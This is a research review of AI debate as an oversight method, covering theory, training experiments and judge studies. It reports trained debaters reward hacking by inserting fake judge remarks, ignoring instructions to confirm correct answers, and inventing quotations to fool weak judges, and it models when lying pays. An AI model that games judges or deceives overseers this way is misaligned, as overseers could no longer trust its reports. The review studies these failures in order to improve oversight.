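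The developer chooses *ρ* in advance, and the stakes rise by that factor in each round. An honest Alice may lose a little in the early rounds while Bob spreads his error around, but she gains more than she lost when Bob has to tell the truth or face the human judgement. If her argument is less stable than the chosen *ρ* allows, that gain may not cover her earlier losses, and she can lose while telling the truth.

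So the protocol excludes questions for which Alice can find only delicate arguments. Many mathematical proofs are delicate, since a single wrong step ruins them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having a computer check mathematical sub-claims and reserving this kind of debate for claims that depend on many pieces of uncertain evidence. Alice needs only one stable way to split the question, but she must also answer every sub-claim that arises. An expert with a correct intuition still can't get the answer accepted if she can defend it only through a long chain of steps.

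Without stability, the judge misses a true answer that Alice knew, but still doesn't accept a false one. Developers could notice this failure, because Alice's average reward would fall below a threshold they can calculate.

### Checking an argument without finding its flaw

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* covers the same class of questions with simpler rules. Alice splits her claim into sub-claims and says which are true. Bob first checks how sensitive the conclusion is to errors, and Alice loses at once if it is too sensitive. Otherwise, Bob picks a sub-claim at random, using odds he works out from the structure of the argument, and the debate continues there until a human judges the last claim.

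The measure of sensitivity is fractional block sensitivity, which is equivalent to *ρ*. A set of sub-claims is a sensitive block if reversing Alice's answers to all of them would change the conclusion. Bob gives each sub-claim a weight so that every sensitive block has a total weight of at least 1. The fractional block sensitivity is the smallest sum of all the weights that he can achieve. In the drug example, every sensitive block contains at least 15 of the 60 supporting studies, so a weight of 1/15 on each of those 60 is enough, and the sum is 4. If Alice had claimed that 50 of 99 studies supported the drug, one error would reverse the majority. Each of the 50 would then need a weight of 1, and Bob could object that the argument was too sensitive.

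Bob picks each sub-claim with a probability proportional to its weight. If Alice's conclusion is false, the sub-claims she got wrong must form a sensitive block, so he picks one of them with a probability of at least 1/*ρ*, which is 1/4 in the drug example. If she splits her claims three times, with a sensitivity of 4 each time, one run of the debate catches her with a probability of at least 1/64, and about 190 runs would catch her 95 per cent of the time. With 90 sub-claims in each split, checking everything would mean judging 729,000 claims.

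*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* describes honesty as a dominant strategy for both debaters, meaning it does best whatever the other side does. In its protocol, an honest Alice with a suitable argument always wins, and an honest Bob can use the same recipe against any dishonest Alice on any question. For Bob, the dominance claim applies to many repeated runs. In a single run, a Bob who knew where Alice usually put her false claims would do better to look there than to follow the recipe. In prover-estimator debate, by contrast, Bob's winning strategy depends on Alice's, and the guarantee holds only on average over many questions.

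Honest play also doesn't require Bob to contribute any knowledge of the subject. He has to understand how the conclusion depends on the sub-claims, but he could play honestly while knowing nothing about drugs. The protocol avoids the problem of obfuscation by making Bob's private information unnecessary, so it doesn't reward him for revealing it.

The paper also proves that no other protocol can do much better under the same assumptions. If an argument has *d* levels and every split has a sensitivity of at least *ρ*, a checker that is right with probability at least 1 − *ε* needs at least (1 − 2*ε*)*ρ*^*d* human judgements. With three levels, a sensitivity of 4 and 95 per cent accuracy, the minimum is 58. If every split needs all of its ten sub-claims, the minimum rises to 900 for 1,000 final claims, so debate saves few human judgements.

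The lower bound assumes that the final claims are all different and that the only way to learn about human judgement is to ask for it, one question at a time. It counts Bob's questions as well as the judge's. If Bob already knew where the flaw was, he could point to it, and one judgement would be enough. The bound therefore applies to debates in which Bob has no useful private information about the flaw. The paper suggests using Bob's ability to solve the problems as one possible way to avoid it.

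### A first attempt to train a prover and an estimator

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tested whether language models could learn prover-estimator debate. Both debaters started as copies of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which has about 1 billion parameters. They debated multiple-choice questions about long passages, and two stronger models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, stood in for the human judge. Guan and Hou trained the debaters for up to 100 iterations, updating the estimator in every iteration and the prover in every fifth.

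They also replaced the theory's zero-sum reward with simpler ones. They trained the estimator on correct labels from the stronger models, penalizing it by the squared error of each probability. They rewarded the prover for finding sub-claims that the estimator had misjudged and for making arguments that led to the right answer.

Neither debater learned much. The estimator's errors fluctuated throughout, and its accuracy stayed around 60 per cent. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and it behaved much like the original model. Runs with 3-billion and 8-billion-parameter models were no better, even though the 8-billion run took four days for 120 iterations. In a sample debate from the 3-billion run, the prover's sub-claims were barely related to the claims they were supposed to support, and the estimator answered close to 50 per cent every time.

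Guan and Hou conclude that the failure is structural, because incentives that work in equilibrium may not give a model a training signal it can learn from. That may be true, but their experiment can't distinguish this from a simpler explanation, that the models were too weak. A prover that can't split a claim into relevant parts can't respond to the incentives. The estimator couldn't judge the sub-claims even though it learned directly from labels, which is more help than it gets in the theory. Guan and Hou list model size, short debates and noisy labels as limitations. They didn't measure obfuscation, and they report no results for direct answering or ordinary debate, the two methods they had planned to compare.

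The experiment also provides little evidence about disclosure, since both debaters worked from the same passage and the prover never developed a strategy of its own. It does show that a protocol with good equilibria can fail before the debaters get close to those equilibria.

### Debaters trained on a hidden text

An older experiment had more success with a simpler game. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 to debate questions about short stories. Each debater defended an assigned answer in two speeches. The judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo that the researchers had fine-tuned on human verdicts, could see the story only through the debaters' quotations. The researchers first trained the debater on transcripts of earlier debates, then had it produce pairs of speeches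 for the same side and trained it to prefer the speech that left the judge more confident in that side.

The trained debater won 67 per cent of its debates against versions of itself from other stages of training, up from 31 per cent before the second step. The judge's accuracy on 433 new questions rose by 4 percentage points, although training had not rewarded the debaters for making the judge more accurate. Consultants trained to persuade the same judge without an opponent became more convincing but did not make the judge more accurate.

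This study comes closest to measuring disclosure directly. After training, the debaters' speeches contained 96 per cent more quoted words, while the consultants' contained 70 per cent fewer, though the consultants' change was barely significant. Of what a trained consultant quoted in its second speech, 98 per cent repeated its first. The earlier two-debater example predicted that a rival would not change how much a debater discloses, but in that example a debater lost nothing by showing a proof, and a proof always decided the debate. Arnesen and colleagues suggest that an unsupported assertion looks weaker beside an opponent's evidence, which would give a debater a reason to quote more.

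Debaters can quote more without disclosing everything they know. Each debater had an assigned side, and a word count doesn't show whether it ever quoted a passage that hurt its case. Neither debater needed to quote such passages, because its opponent could read the same story and quote them. The experiment therefore doesn't cover knowledge that only one debater has.

Arnesen and colleagues also compared debate with three forms of consultancy to find out what was helping the judge.

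| What the judge sees | Judge's accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| One consultant, arguing for either answer | 68% |
| A consultant for each answer, judged separately and averaged | 72% |
| A consultant for each answer, judged together | 75% |
| Two debaters who can read each other's speeches | 77% |

Most of the gain in accuracy came from hearing evidence for both answers, and only the last two points came with debate itself. Debates with one speech per side, in which nobody could reply, were as accurate as debates with two. These debaters had learned to present evidence for their own side, but there was little sign that they had learned to expose flaws in the other side's case, or that the judge could use such criticism when they offered it.

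### Critics trained against a weaker judge

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, published in August 2026, used stronger models and no hidden text. A Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model played both Alice, who solved a maths problem, and Bob, who argued that her solution was wrong. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which was not trained. The researchers compared debate with plain RLAIF, in which the judge saw only Alice's solution, and with training that rewarded Alice directly for correct answers. Except in that last comparison, they used the known correct answers only to measure the results.

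Under plain RLAIF, Alice soon learned reward hacking, which means earning more reward by exploiting the judge's errors instead of doing the task better. She inserted fake remarks from the judge or Bob into her solutions. About 90 per cent of her solutions contained them 30 per cent of the way through training, and almost all did by 60 per cent. Her reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. With Bob in the debate, she didn't develop these tricks, the judge's verdicts stayed about as reliable as before, and her accuracy held near its peak.

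Alice's accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent with debate and 72.6 per cent with plain RLAIF. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3 per cent, so debate closed about 45 per cent of the gap left by plain RLAIF. The two-point gain is small, and the statistics overstate its certainty because they treat several attempts at the same problem as independent. It matters more that accuracy lasted under debate, because a developer can't tell when to stop training if nobody knows the right answers, and stopping late under plain RLAIF hurt accuracy.

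These figures measure how well Alice solves problems, which can improve even if Bob tells the judge very little. Bob's behaviour is better evidence about disclosure, and it is mixed. He learned to point out steps that Alice had skipped, which the judge found useful, but he also learned to quibble over the wording of problems. Early in training he often admitted that a solution was correct. By the end he rarely did, even when his prompt told him to confirm correct solutions and never to mislead the judge. Bob's reward was whatever Alice didn't get, so confirming her answer lowered it, and he learned not to. The prompts that made Chen and colleagues' debaters more collaborative might also stop working if someone trained those debaters to win.

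The reward could also override an instruction to give wrong answers. Alice followed the instruction at first, then learned to ignore it and solve the problems, because correct solutions were easier to defend.

When the researchers weakened the judge by switching off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words, Bob relied mostly on bluffs, such as invented quotations and false claims that Alice had misread the question. Nearly all his valid criticisms concerned copying mistakes. Letting Alice reply made the judge more reliable and restored her accuracy almost to its level with the normal judge, although her replies were full of capital letters and accusations. With a judge this weak, Bob could earn as much from an invented flaw as from a real one, so his reward no longer depended on what he knew.

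Even with the normal judge, the results depended on limiting Bob's criticism to between 50 and 150 words. In early runs without a limit, Bob wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. The researchers think debaters will usually learn to exploit the judge unless something restrains them. But a short limit also keeps Bob from explaining a subtle error properly, so he can't pass on some of what he knows.

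Another team had more trouble controlling reward hacking. According to *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Wells and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on maths problems in a similar debate with a weaker AI judge. Alice's accuracy rose, but Bob learned to win with spurious criticisms, and reward hacking got worse over time. The August paper attributes the difference partly to the maths problems. The Qwen3 model could already solve most of them before training, which the paper suggests is why Wells and colleagues limited its hidden reasoning to 768 tokens. The two experiments also used different models and training methods, so comparing them can't show which difference mattered. In both, Alice became more accurate while Bob learned to mislead.

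To test whether Bob was failing because he didn't know which solutions were wrong, the August researchers then trained him separately on solutions from a fixed Alice, with rewards based on the correct answers. He learned reasonably well when rewarded for saying whether each solution was right, but improved only slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. The two rewards aren't directly comparable, and the researchers don't know whether the judge's verdicts were too erratic for Bob to learn from or too hard to change. But Bob had nothing to gain from misleading anyone in this test, and he still struggled to convey what he could learn. Rewarding a debater for informing the judge removes the motive to withhold information, but the judge must still be able to follow the explanation.

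## What judges gain from debaters' knowledge in experiments

Debates have improved judges' verdicts most clearly when the debaters had read a text that the judge couldn't see. When the debaters' only advantage was being more capable than the judge, the gains were smaller and less consistent, and some judges did worse after reading a debate than before it.

### Hidden texts

The earliest experiments on hidden texts found no benefit from debate. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) tested debates of one or two turns on QuALITY, a set of hard reading-comprehension questions about long texts. They reported the single-turn results in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*.

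Michael and colleagues used longer debates on questions from the same set, and these did help the judges. Their debaters and judges were 19 people at New York University, 12 of them undergraduates on its debate team. The judge could question the debaters and chose when to stop, losing a few hundredths of a point for each extra round. Judges were right in 84 per cent of 154 debates and 74 per cent of 96 consultancies, a difference that would arise by chance about 4 per cent of the time. Because some questions were flawed, Michael and colleagues estimated that even a perfect reader of the story would score about 92.5 per cent.

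*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) replaced the human debaters with AI systems. Its best debater was GPT-4 Turbo, which wrote 16 versions of each argument and used the one that another copy of the model rated most persuasive. The table shows how often judges in each study were right. The first two rows come from Michael and colleagues, who did not test judges on the question alone.

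| Debaters | Judge | Question alone | Consultancy | Debate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | People | not tested | 74% | 84% |
| GPT-4 | People | not tested | 80% | 78% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, best of 16 | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, best of 16 | GPT-4 Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Khan and colleagues also gave the AI judge the whole story, and it answered 92.5 per cent of the questions correctly. This score is a practical version of the pooled-knowledge benchmark, because both debaters knew the same text and nothing else was relevant. Debate closed about 60 per cent of the gap between that score and the judge's score without the story or any arguments, while consultancy closed less than 15 per cent. Human judges came close to the 89 per cent that people with the full text had scored in earlier work. But Khan and colleagues used only questions that careful readers had all answered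 correctly, so people with the full text would probably have scored higher on these.

The second row of the table is the exception, apparently because GPT-4 used the story poorly. In debates, it quoted about 127 characters of new text per round, compared with 362 for human debaters, and 35 per cent of what it quoted had already been quoted. As a consultant, it was also bad at deceiving judges, who were right more often when it argued for the wrong answer (87 per cent) than when it argued for the right one (74 per cent). Consultancy looked good in that row because the consultant was weak, and this will probably change as models improve.

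### How quotations made evidence checkable

Khan and colleagues used software to verify quotations, as Michael and colleagues had, and told the judge to trust only verified ones. To find out how much this mattered, they had GPT-4 Turbo judge three kinds of debate, in which the debaters could use only arguments, only quotations, or both.

The judge was most accurate with quotations alone and less accurate with quotations and arguments together. It was least accurate with arguments alone, because a debater with the wrong answer could invent a version of the story in which that answer was right. So the debaters' arguments, which were largely cheap talk, helped the wrong side more than the right one. The same was true in consultancy. Khan and colleagues kept the arguments in their main experiments because people find a debate without them hard to read. They did not run this comparison with human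 judges, but 81 per cent of the human judges who answered a survey said they relied mostly on quotations.

More quotation doesn't always make a judge better informed. In the study by Michael and colleagues, human consultants quoted slightly more per round than a pair of debaters did, and by the end they had revealed 5.8 per cent of the story, compared with 3.5 per cent in debates. Their judges still did worse. Michael and colleagues suggest that a claim becomes more credible when a well-informed opponent fails to refute it, so debaters can establish some points without quoting anything, while consultants have no opponent to test their claims.

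### What debaters left out

Both teams went back over the wrong verdicts to find out what had gone wrong, and they found different problems in consultancy and debate.

The main problem in consultancy was that consultants withheld evidence. Michael and colleagues found that in 52 per cent of wrong verdicts the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant, and Khan and colleagues found the same in 74 per cent. The consultants quoted passages that seemed to support the wrong answer and avoided those that would have refuted it. Judges asked for contrary evidence but, as Dye's model of disclosure predicts, often couldn't tell whether the consultant was hiding it or there was none.

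In debates, the main problem was that the honest debater overlooked or failed to use good evidence, which contributed to 46 per cent of the wrong verdicts in the first study and 67 per cent in the second. Often the story contained a sentence that would have settled the question, but the honest debater quoted something else or repeated an earlier quotation. Disclosing the sentence would have helped that debater win, so the omission was a mistake rather than withholding. The figures from Michael and colleagues rest on only about 25 wrong verdicts in each format, and a wrong verdict could have several causes.

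If that diagnosis is right, making the AI systems better at winning should make judges' verdicts more accurate in debate and less accurate in consultancy. Khan and colleagues found this pattern when they varied how hard they optimised their models for persuasiveness. They optimised by selecting among outputs, without training any model, but their result agrees with what Arnesen and colleagues later found with trained debaters.

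Judges also made mistakes. In 38 per cent of the wrong debate verdicts that Michael and colleagues examined, the judge had missed a clear argument from the honest debater. In 25 per cent, the judge had stopped after a single round, before anyone could reply to a lie. In the experiments by Khan and colleagues, people who could question the debaters were no more accurate than people who only read the transcript.

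Neither these studies nor the experiment by Arnesen and colleagues covers knowledge that only one debater has. These studies also favour knowledge that debaters can quote. Khan and colleagues found that in 26 per cent of the wrong debate verdicts, the right answer was hard to demonstrate with quotations from the story.

### Superior skill without a hidden text

In *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested debates with and without a hidden text. Without the hidden text, debate did not consistently beat having the judge answer directly. According to Carro and colleagues, debate could lower accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model.

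Kenton, Siegel and colleagues also let the AI systems choose which answer to defend, as Irving and colleagues had originally proposed. Judges then accepted wrong answers less often in debate than in consultancy. Letting the systems choose is a more realistic test of what a developer would see, because a capable model usually picks the right answer when it can. But it makes accuracy harder to interpret, since a high score may come from the system choosing well rather than the judge learning anything.

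*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* later found that debate without a hidden text helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

### A large test with people and AI judges

The most detailed recent evidence on this kind of knowledge gap comes from Carro and colleagues, who tested 507 people and a range of AI judges. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments, such as nuclear fusion and supersonic aircraft. One pair consisted of the claim that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s and the claim that it only funded research into them before concluding that they weren't viable.

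Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair of statements. Each defended an assigned statement in three simultaneous turns of up to 100 words. Neither had a privileged document or a way to certify quotations. The instructions told participants not to look anything up, so they could check the debaters' claims only against what they already knew. If a debater mentioned that Concorde had carried passengers, for example, a participant who had heard of Concorde would find that persuasive.

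The researchers first asked each participant a general question, such as whether anyone had ever built a working supersonic aircraft. They used the answers to balance each condition, so that about half the participants began with the right general belief and half with the wrong one. Participants then chose between the two specific statements, read one debate or took part in one consultancy, and chose again.

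Among the 92 people in the main debate condition, accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. Nineteen people switched to the right statement and four to the wrong one. Among the 80 people in the consultancy condition, accuracy fell from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, as 16 people switched to the right statement and 18 to the wrong one. Consultancy nevertheless raised people's average confidence from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale, more than debate did.

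The rise with debate is statistically significant, but the score started below the 50 per cent expected from guessing, so a group that ignored the debate and guessed again would also have improved. The final score is not conclusive either, since 92 people flipping coins would do at least as well about 9 per cent of the time. The changes of mind are better evidence, because 19 of the 23 people who switched moved to the right answer, compared with about 13 or 14 if they had just been guessing again.

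In two other conditions of the study, participants also read a debate and chose again on their own before discussing the question as a group. Adding them to the first 92 gives 324 people, whose accuracy rose from 48.5 to 58.6 per cent, as 58 switched to the right answer and 25 to the wrong one. Debate therefore seems to have informed people, but the gain was closer to 10 points than 16, and about four in ten were still wrong afterwards.

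The comparison with consultancy is less certain. People who read a debate ended up 9 points more accurate than people who questioned a consultant, but with groups of 92 and 80, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from −6 to +24 points. The debate group's change in accuracy was about 19 points higher than the consultancy group's, partly because the debate group started lower.

Carro and colleagues tested whether people had learned anything more general by asking another group, after the debate, about a different statement on the same topic. The group's accuracy was 58.4 per cent, compared with 50.6 per cent on the first statement, but the increase could have been due to chance.

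Combining verdicts helped more. When the researchers grouped people in threes and weighted each vote by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8 per cent before the debate to 65.3 per cent after it. Letting people discuss the debate did not raise accuracy further, although it made them more confident.

### Why the AI judges gained less

Carro and colleagues showed the same debates to eight AI judges. The table gives each judge's accuracy when the researchers had not told it what to believe. The last column is the probability of a change in accuracy at least as large as the one observed if debate had no effect, adjusted for the number of tests.

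| Judge | Before debate | After debate | Probability by chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | 0.044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | 0.068 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.4% | 62.8% | 0.17 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 68.2% | 58.6% | 0.48 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | below 0.01 |

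The only clear changes were an improvement for GPT-5.2 and a decline for Gemma. Claude Sonnet 4's decline was just short of statistical significance at the usual 5 per cent level. Its accuracy also fell under consultancy, from 84.4 to 76.6 per cent, so there was no sign that a second debater helped this judge.

Carro and colleagues suggest that the larger models gained little because they already knew most of the answers. For example, a judge that learned about Concorde in training can't learn much about supersonic flight from a debate. This fits the hidden-text results, where the judge couldn't know the story and had much more to gain.

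It doesn't explain why the small models got worse. They knew less, so they had more to learn, but they were also poor at weighing the arguments. Llama was right 83.3 per cent of the time when the argument for the true statement came first and 42.4 per cent when it came second. For Gemma, the figures were 67.7 and 27.3 per cent. Such judges decide largely by the order of the arguments, and a debater can do little to change that by disclosing what it knows.

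The researchers also instructed each AI judge to hold either the true or the false general belief, to make the judges more like the human participants, about half of whom held the false one. Average accuracy before the debate was therefore about 50 per cent by design and does not measure how much the models knew. The averages also obscure differences between the two groups. GPT-5.2's overall accuracy rose from 51.5 to 52.5 per cent, but it rose from 86.4 to 99.5 per cent when the model was given the true belief and fell from 16.7 to 5.6 per cent when it was given the false one. Gemini 2.5 Pro was easier to correct, with its accuracy rising from 3.5 to 20.2 per cent when it was given the false belief.

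These figures may partly measure how well a model plays a role. The judge had instructions to answer from the assigned point of view but to change its mind if the debate gave strong enough reasons, and models may have resolved that conflict differently. Even so, a developer whose AI judge has a mistaken view of a subject has reason to worry that debate will reinforce that view.

No expert checked the study's 100 pairs of statements, and the questions were about unfamiliar facts and needed little reasoning. The two debaters were copies of one model, and nobody rewarded them for winning. The experiment therefore tests whether a judge benefits from a knowledgeable model's arguments, but provides little evidence about whether a model trained to win would disclose the same facts.

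### Judges with strong beliefs

Carro and colleagues chose subjects on which most people have weak opinions. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) used claims about COVID-19 and climate change, on which people are likely to have stronger opinions, and divided its judges into those with mainstream beliefs and those with sceptical ones. Debate did better than consultancy in these experiments. Human judges gained less than in the later study, although they were also more accurate to begin with. AI judges given a persona with its own beliefs did better than both human judges and AI judges without a persona.

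A judge's strong beliefs can affect whether a debater is rewarded for disclosing evidence. Suppose a judge is 95 per cent sure of the wrong answer, and the honest debater has a fact that is five times as likely to be true under the right answer as under the wrong one. A judge who weighed the fact properly would raise the probability of the right answer from 5 to about 21 per cent, but the debater would still lose. If the reward depends only on the verdict, disclosing the fact alone brings no reward, and the debater would do better to use the turn for something that might change the verdict, including an appeal to the judge's sympathies. If the reward instead depended on the judge's final probability, disclosing the fact would increase it.

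### How an imperfect judge can reward falsehood

A judge who can't follow or verify a true claim may reward a debater less for it than for a confident false one. Suppose Alice is defending the right answer and has one turn left. She can make a true but technical point, which wins the debate only 55 per cent of the time because the judge often fails to follow it. Or she can make a simple false claim, which wins 80 per cent of the time if nobody exposes it and 20 per cent if somebody does.

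Alice does better by lying if the chance of exposure is below about 42 per cent. Her lie is exposed only if Bob notices that the claim is false and the judge believes him. If Bob notices 70 per cent of the time and the judge then believes him half the time, the chance of exposure is 35 per cent. Alice then wins 59 per cent of the time by lying, so she should lie even though her side is correct. If the judge believed Bob's valid objections 80 per cent of the time, the chance of exposure would be 56 per cent and she would do better with the technical point.

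In at least one debate that Michael and colleagues ran, a human debater with the right answer told a deliberate lie because they thought it would help them win. Judges usually ruled against a debater who was caught in an obvious lie, although nobody had told them to. But some judges gave the wrong verdict after a dishonest debater persuaded them that the honest one had lied. Harsh penalties for lying therefore help judges reach the right verdict only to the extent that judges can tell valid accusations from invented ones.

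Letting the judge verify only a few claims can make the verdict worse. A judge who fully understood what a check could show would never do worse by having one, since they could always ignore the result. But real judges can misread the result in at least two ways. They may confirm a statement that is true but irrelevant, then give the debater who made it credit for the whole argument. They may also fail to find support for a true statement because the source doesn't spell it out, and conclude that the statement is false.

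Suppose a story says that a captain paid a fine, and the honest debater says he paid it "without protest". That is a fair summary, since the story mentions no protest, but a judge who checks whether the text says so will find that it doesn't. If the judge then distrusts everything else that debater says, the check does more harm than good. The dishonest debater, meanwhile, may have opened with the captain's name and the date of the voyage, which any check would confirm.

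Debaters trained against such a judge would learn to fill their turns with statements that are easy to confirm. Evidence that takes several steps to explain would be rewarded less, even if it decided the question. This is less of a problem when the opponent can choose what the judge checks, because the opponent has a reason to point the judge to the claim the argument depends on. The opponent must still know which claim that is, and the judge must understand why it matters.

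AI judges have further weaknesses that debaters could exploit. Khan and colleagues found that their judges preferred longer arguments, even when these were worse, and sometimes believed unverified quotations after being told not to. They limited the length of arguments and showed each debate in both orders to reduce such effects, so a developer who skipped these precautions would probably get worse results.

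### Accuracy or the reward for honesty

Most of these experiments report how often the judge was right. For training, the advantage a debater gains by arguing for the truth matters more. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) proposes measuring this as the difference between an AI system's score when arguing for the true answer and its score when arguing for the false one.

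In many experiments the two measures are equivalent. Suppose a win is worth 1 and a loss 0. If a judge is right with probability *a*, the honest debater earns *a* on average and the dishonest one earns 1 − *a*, so the gap is 2*a* − 1. The same formula holds for consultancy when the consultant argues for the right answer half the time. With Khan and colleagues' human judges, the gap was 0.76 for debate and 0.56 for consultancy.

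When the AI system chooses its own side, accuracy can be high even though the gap is zero. Suppose a consultant picks the right answer 90 per cent of the time and the judge always agrees. Accuracy is 90 per cent, but the consultant would have received the same reward for arguing for the wrong answer, so the gap is zero and training would give it no reason to stay honest. An experiment that lets the system choose its side can detect this only if the researchers also make it argue for the answer it rejected.

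When the reward depends on the judge's confidence, the honest debater can also get a much larger reward than the dishonest one even if the judge's probabilities are unreliable. Suppose two judges are each right 80 per cent of the time, and each debater's reward is the base-2 logarithm of the probability the judge gives to its answer, as in the study by Michael and colleagues. If the first judge always puts 60 per cent on the answer it favours, the honest debater gets 0.35 more than the dishonest one on average. If the second always puts 99 per cent on the answer it favours, the gap is nearly 4. But the second judge is badly overconfident. Scored by the same rule on the probability it gives to the correct answer, it would average −1.34, worse than the −1 it would get by always answering 50–50.

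This problem occurred in an experiment by Michael and colleagues, who scored judges with this rule, minus the small penalty for extra rounds. Judges in human consultancies were right 74 per cent of the time but averaged −1.24, worse than if they had declared 50–50 at the start. Only the judges of human debates scored better than declaring 50–50 would have, with an average of −0.89.

Khan and colleagues came close to measuring the reward gap over a range of skill. They held a tournament among 20 AI debaters and gave each one two ratings, as in chess, one for defending right answers and one for defending wrong answers. Nearly every increase in overall skill went with a larger advantage for the right answer. This is more informative than accuracy at a single level of skill, because it suggests whether training would favor right or wrong answers. The result holds only for debates about a text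 that the judge can't see, with verified quotations.

Neither measure shows how much of the verdict came from the debaters. In Carro and colleagues' debates, the judge, GPT-5.2, was right 90.4 per cent of the time, which gives an honest debater an advantage of 0.81. But the judge's own knowledge would have given that debater an advantage of 0.70 if neither side had said anything useful. The measures also don't capture a debater's incentive to disclose a particular fact, which depends on how much the fact changes its chances of winning while it defends the same answer. To measure that incentive, researchers would have to show judges the same debate with and without the fact.

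## Reward rules that pay for information

A debater rewarded for winning has no reason to disclose a fact that won't change the verdict, and has a reason to hide one that would make it lose. An overseer can keep rewarding the winner but choose the winner by a rule that draws out more of the information each side is able to show. This doesn't require anyone to know the true answer, but it can't bring out a fact that hurts the debater who holds it. The overseer can instead reward debaters for what the judge learns from them, which can bring out such facts if the overseer can later find out what was true.

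### When the judge hears only two arguments

Glazer and Rubinstein (2001), in *Debates and Decisions*, looked for the best debate rules when a listener has time for only two arguments. Five equally important considerations each favour one of two outcomes, and the listener wants the outcome that at least three of them favour. Both debaters know which outcome each one favours. Debaters can raise only considerations that favour their own side, so they can't lie or volunteer a point for the other side. There are 32 possible combinations of considerations, and the best rule gives the wrong outcome in the fewest.

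Suppose only Alice speaks. If any two arguments are enough for her to win, she wins wrongly whenever exactly two considerations favour her, which happens in 10 of the 32 cases. The listener can reduce the number of mistakes to four by requiring her to present either two of considerations 1, 2 and 3, or both 4 and 5. Alice can always find such a pair when three considerations favour her, but when two do, she can find one in only four of the ten cases.

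If Alice and Bob each make one argument at the same time, no rule does better than five mistakes. If Alice speaks first and Bob replies, the minimum is three, and this rule achieves it:

| Alice raises | Bob wins only if he replies with |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 or 5 |
| 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 or 5 |
| 5 | 1 or 4 |

The rule works because Bob's reply also reveals which arguments he doesn't have. If Alice raises consideration 1 and Bob answers with 3, the listener hears one argument for each side and can infer that 2 also favours Alice, because Bob would have answered with 2 if he could. Neither 1 nor 3 works as a reply to the other, so whichever Alice raises first beats the one Bob answers with. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that every optimal rule in their model is sequential and has an inconsistency of this sort.

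People's intuitions about replies follow a similar pattern. Glazer and Rubinstein asked 38 students to counter evidence that education had got worse in Bangkok with equally good evidence that it had improved in Mexico City, Manila, Cairo or Brussels. Half chose Manila, the city closest to Bangkok, although its location has no bearing on the question. They also asked 58 students whether to answer an expert's report on Tuesday's television with one from Wednesday's or Thursday's, and 69 per cent preferred Wednesday's. A listener might take a distant reply as a sign that the debater had no closer one.

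Glazer and Rubinstein studied the logic of debate and didn't mean their table as a practical rule. To use a similar table, a judge would need a fixed list of considerations with known weights, and overseers rarely have one for the questions they find hard. But the example shows that a judge with very little time can learn from arguments it never hears, even though the debaters only want to win.

### Finding out who has more evidence

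Heckett and Conitzer (2025), in *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, apply the same idea to much larger bodies of evidence. In their example, a politician wants to know whether minimum wage increases have mostly coincided with higher or lower productivity. Of 40 such increases, one side can cite 32 and the other 8, but the politician doesn't know which side is which. Two economists know the whole record, and each wants to win. The politician has time to check four cases from each.

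The politician learns nothing from four valid cases on each side, because either economist can find four. But the economist with 32 cases can choose among 35,960 different sets of four, while the other has only 70. So the politician randomly ranks every set that either economist could present, publishes the ranking, and promises to side with whoever presents the higher-ranked set. Each economist does best by presenting their highest-ranked set. Only 70 of the 36,030 sets belong to the weaker side, so it wins about 0.2 per cent of the time.

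The ranking is unrelated to wages. Heckett and Conitzer compare it to a politician's claim that examples from countries with seven-letter names are more impressive. An economist with more examples is more likely to have one that fits, however arbitrary the test. Larger sets make the weaker side less likely to win. It would win 20 per cent of the time with one case each, about 5 per cent with two, and about 1 per cent with three.

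In this example, ranking saves hardly any work. The politician could ask one economist for nine cases, which only the stronger side has, and be certain after one extra check. Ranking saves more work when there is more evidence. If the sides had 3,200 and 800 cases, a judge who wanted certainty would have to ask for 801, while ranking sets of four would still give the wrong answer only about 0.4 per cent of the time.

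More generally, suppose the side that should win has at least *m* possible presentations and the other side has at most *n*. A random ranking then errs with probability at most *n*/(*m* + *n*). Heckett and Conitzer also construct games in which every rule errs with probability at least *n*/(2*m*). So when the debaters don't know each other's evidence, no other method can guarantee an error probability below about half that of a random ranking.

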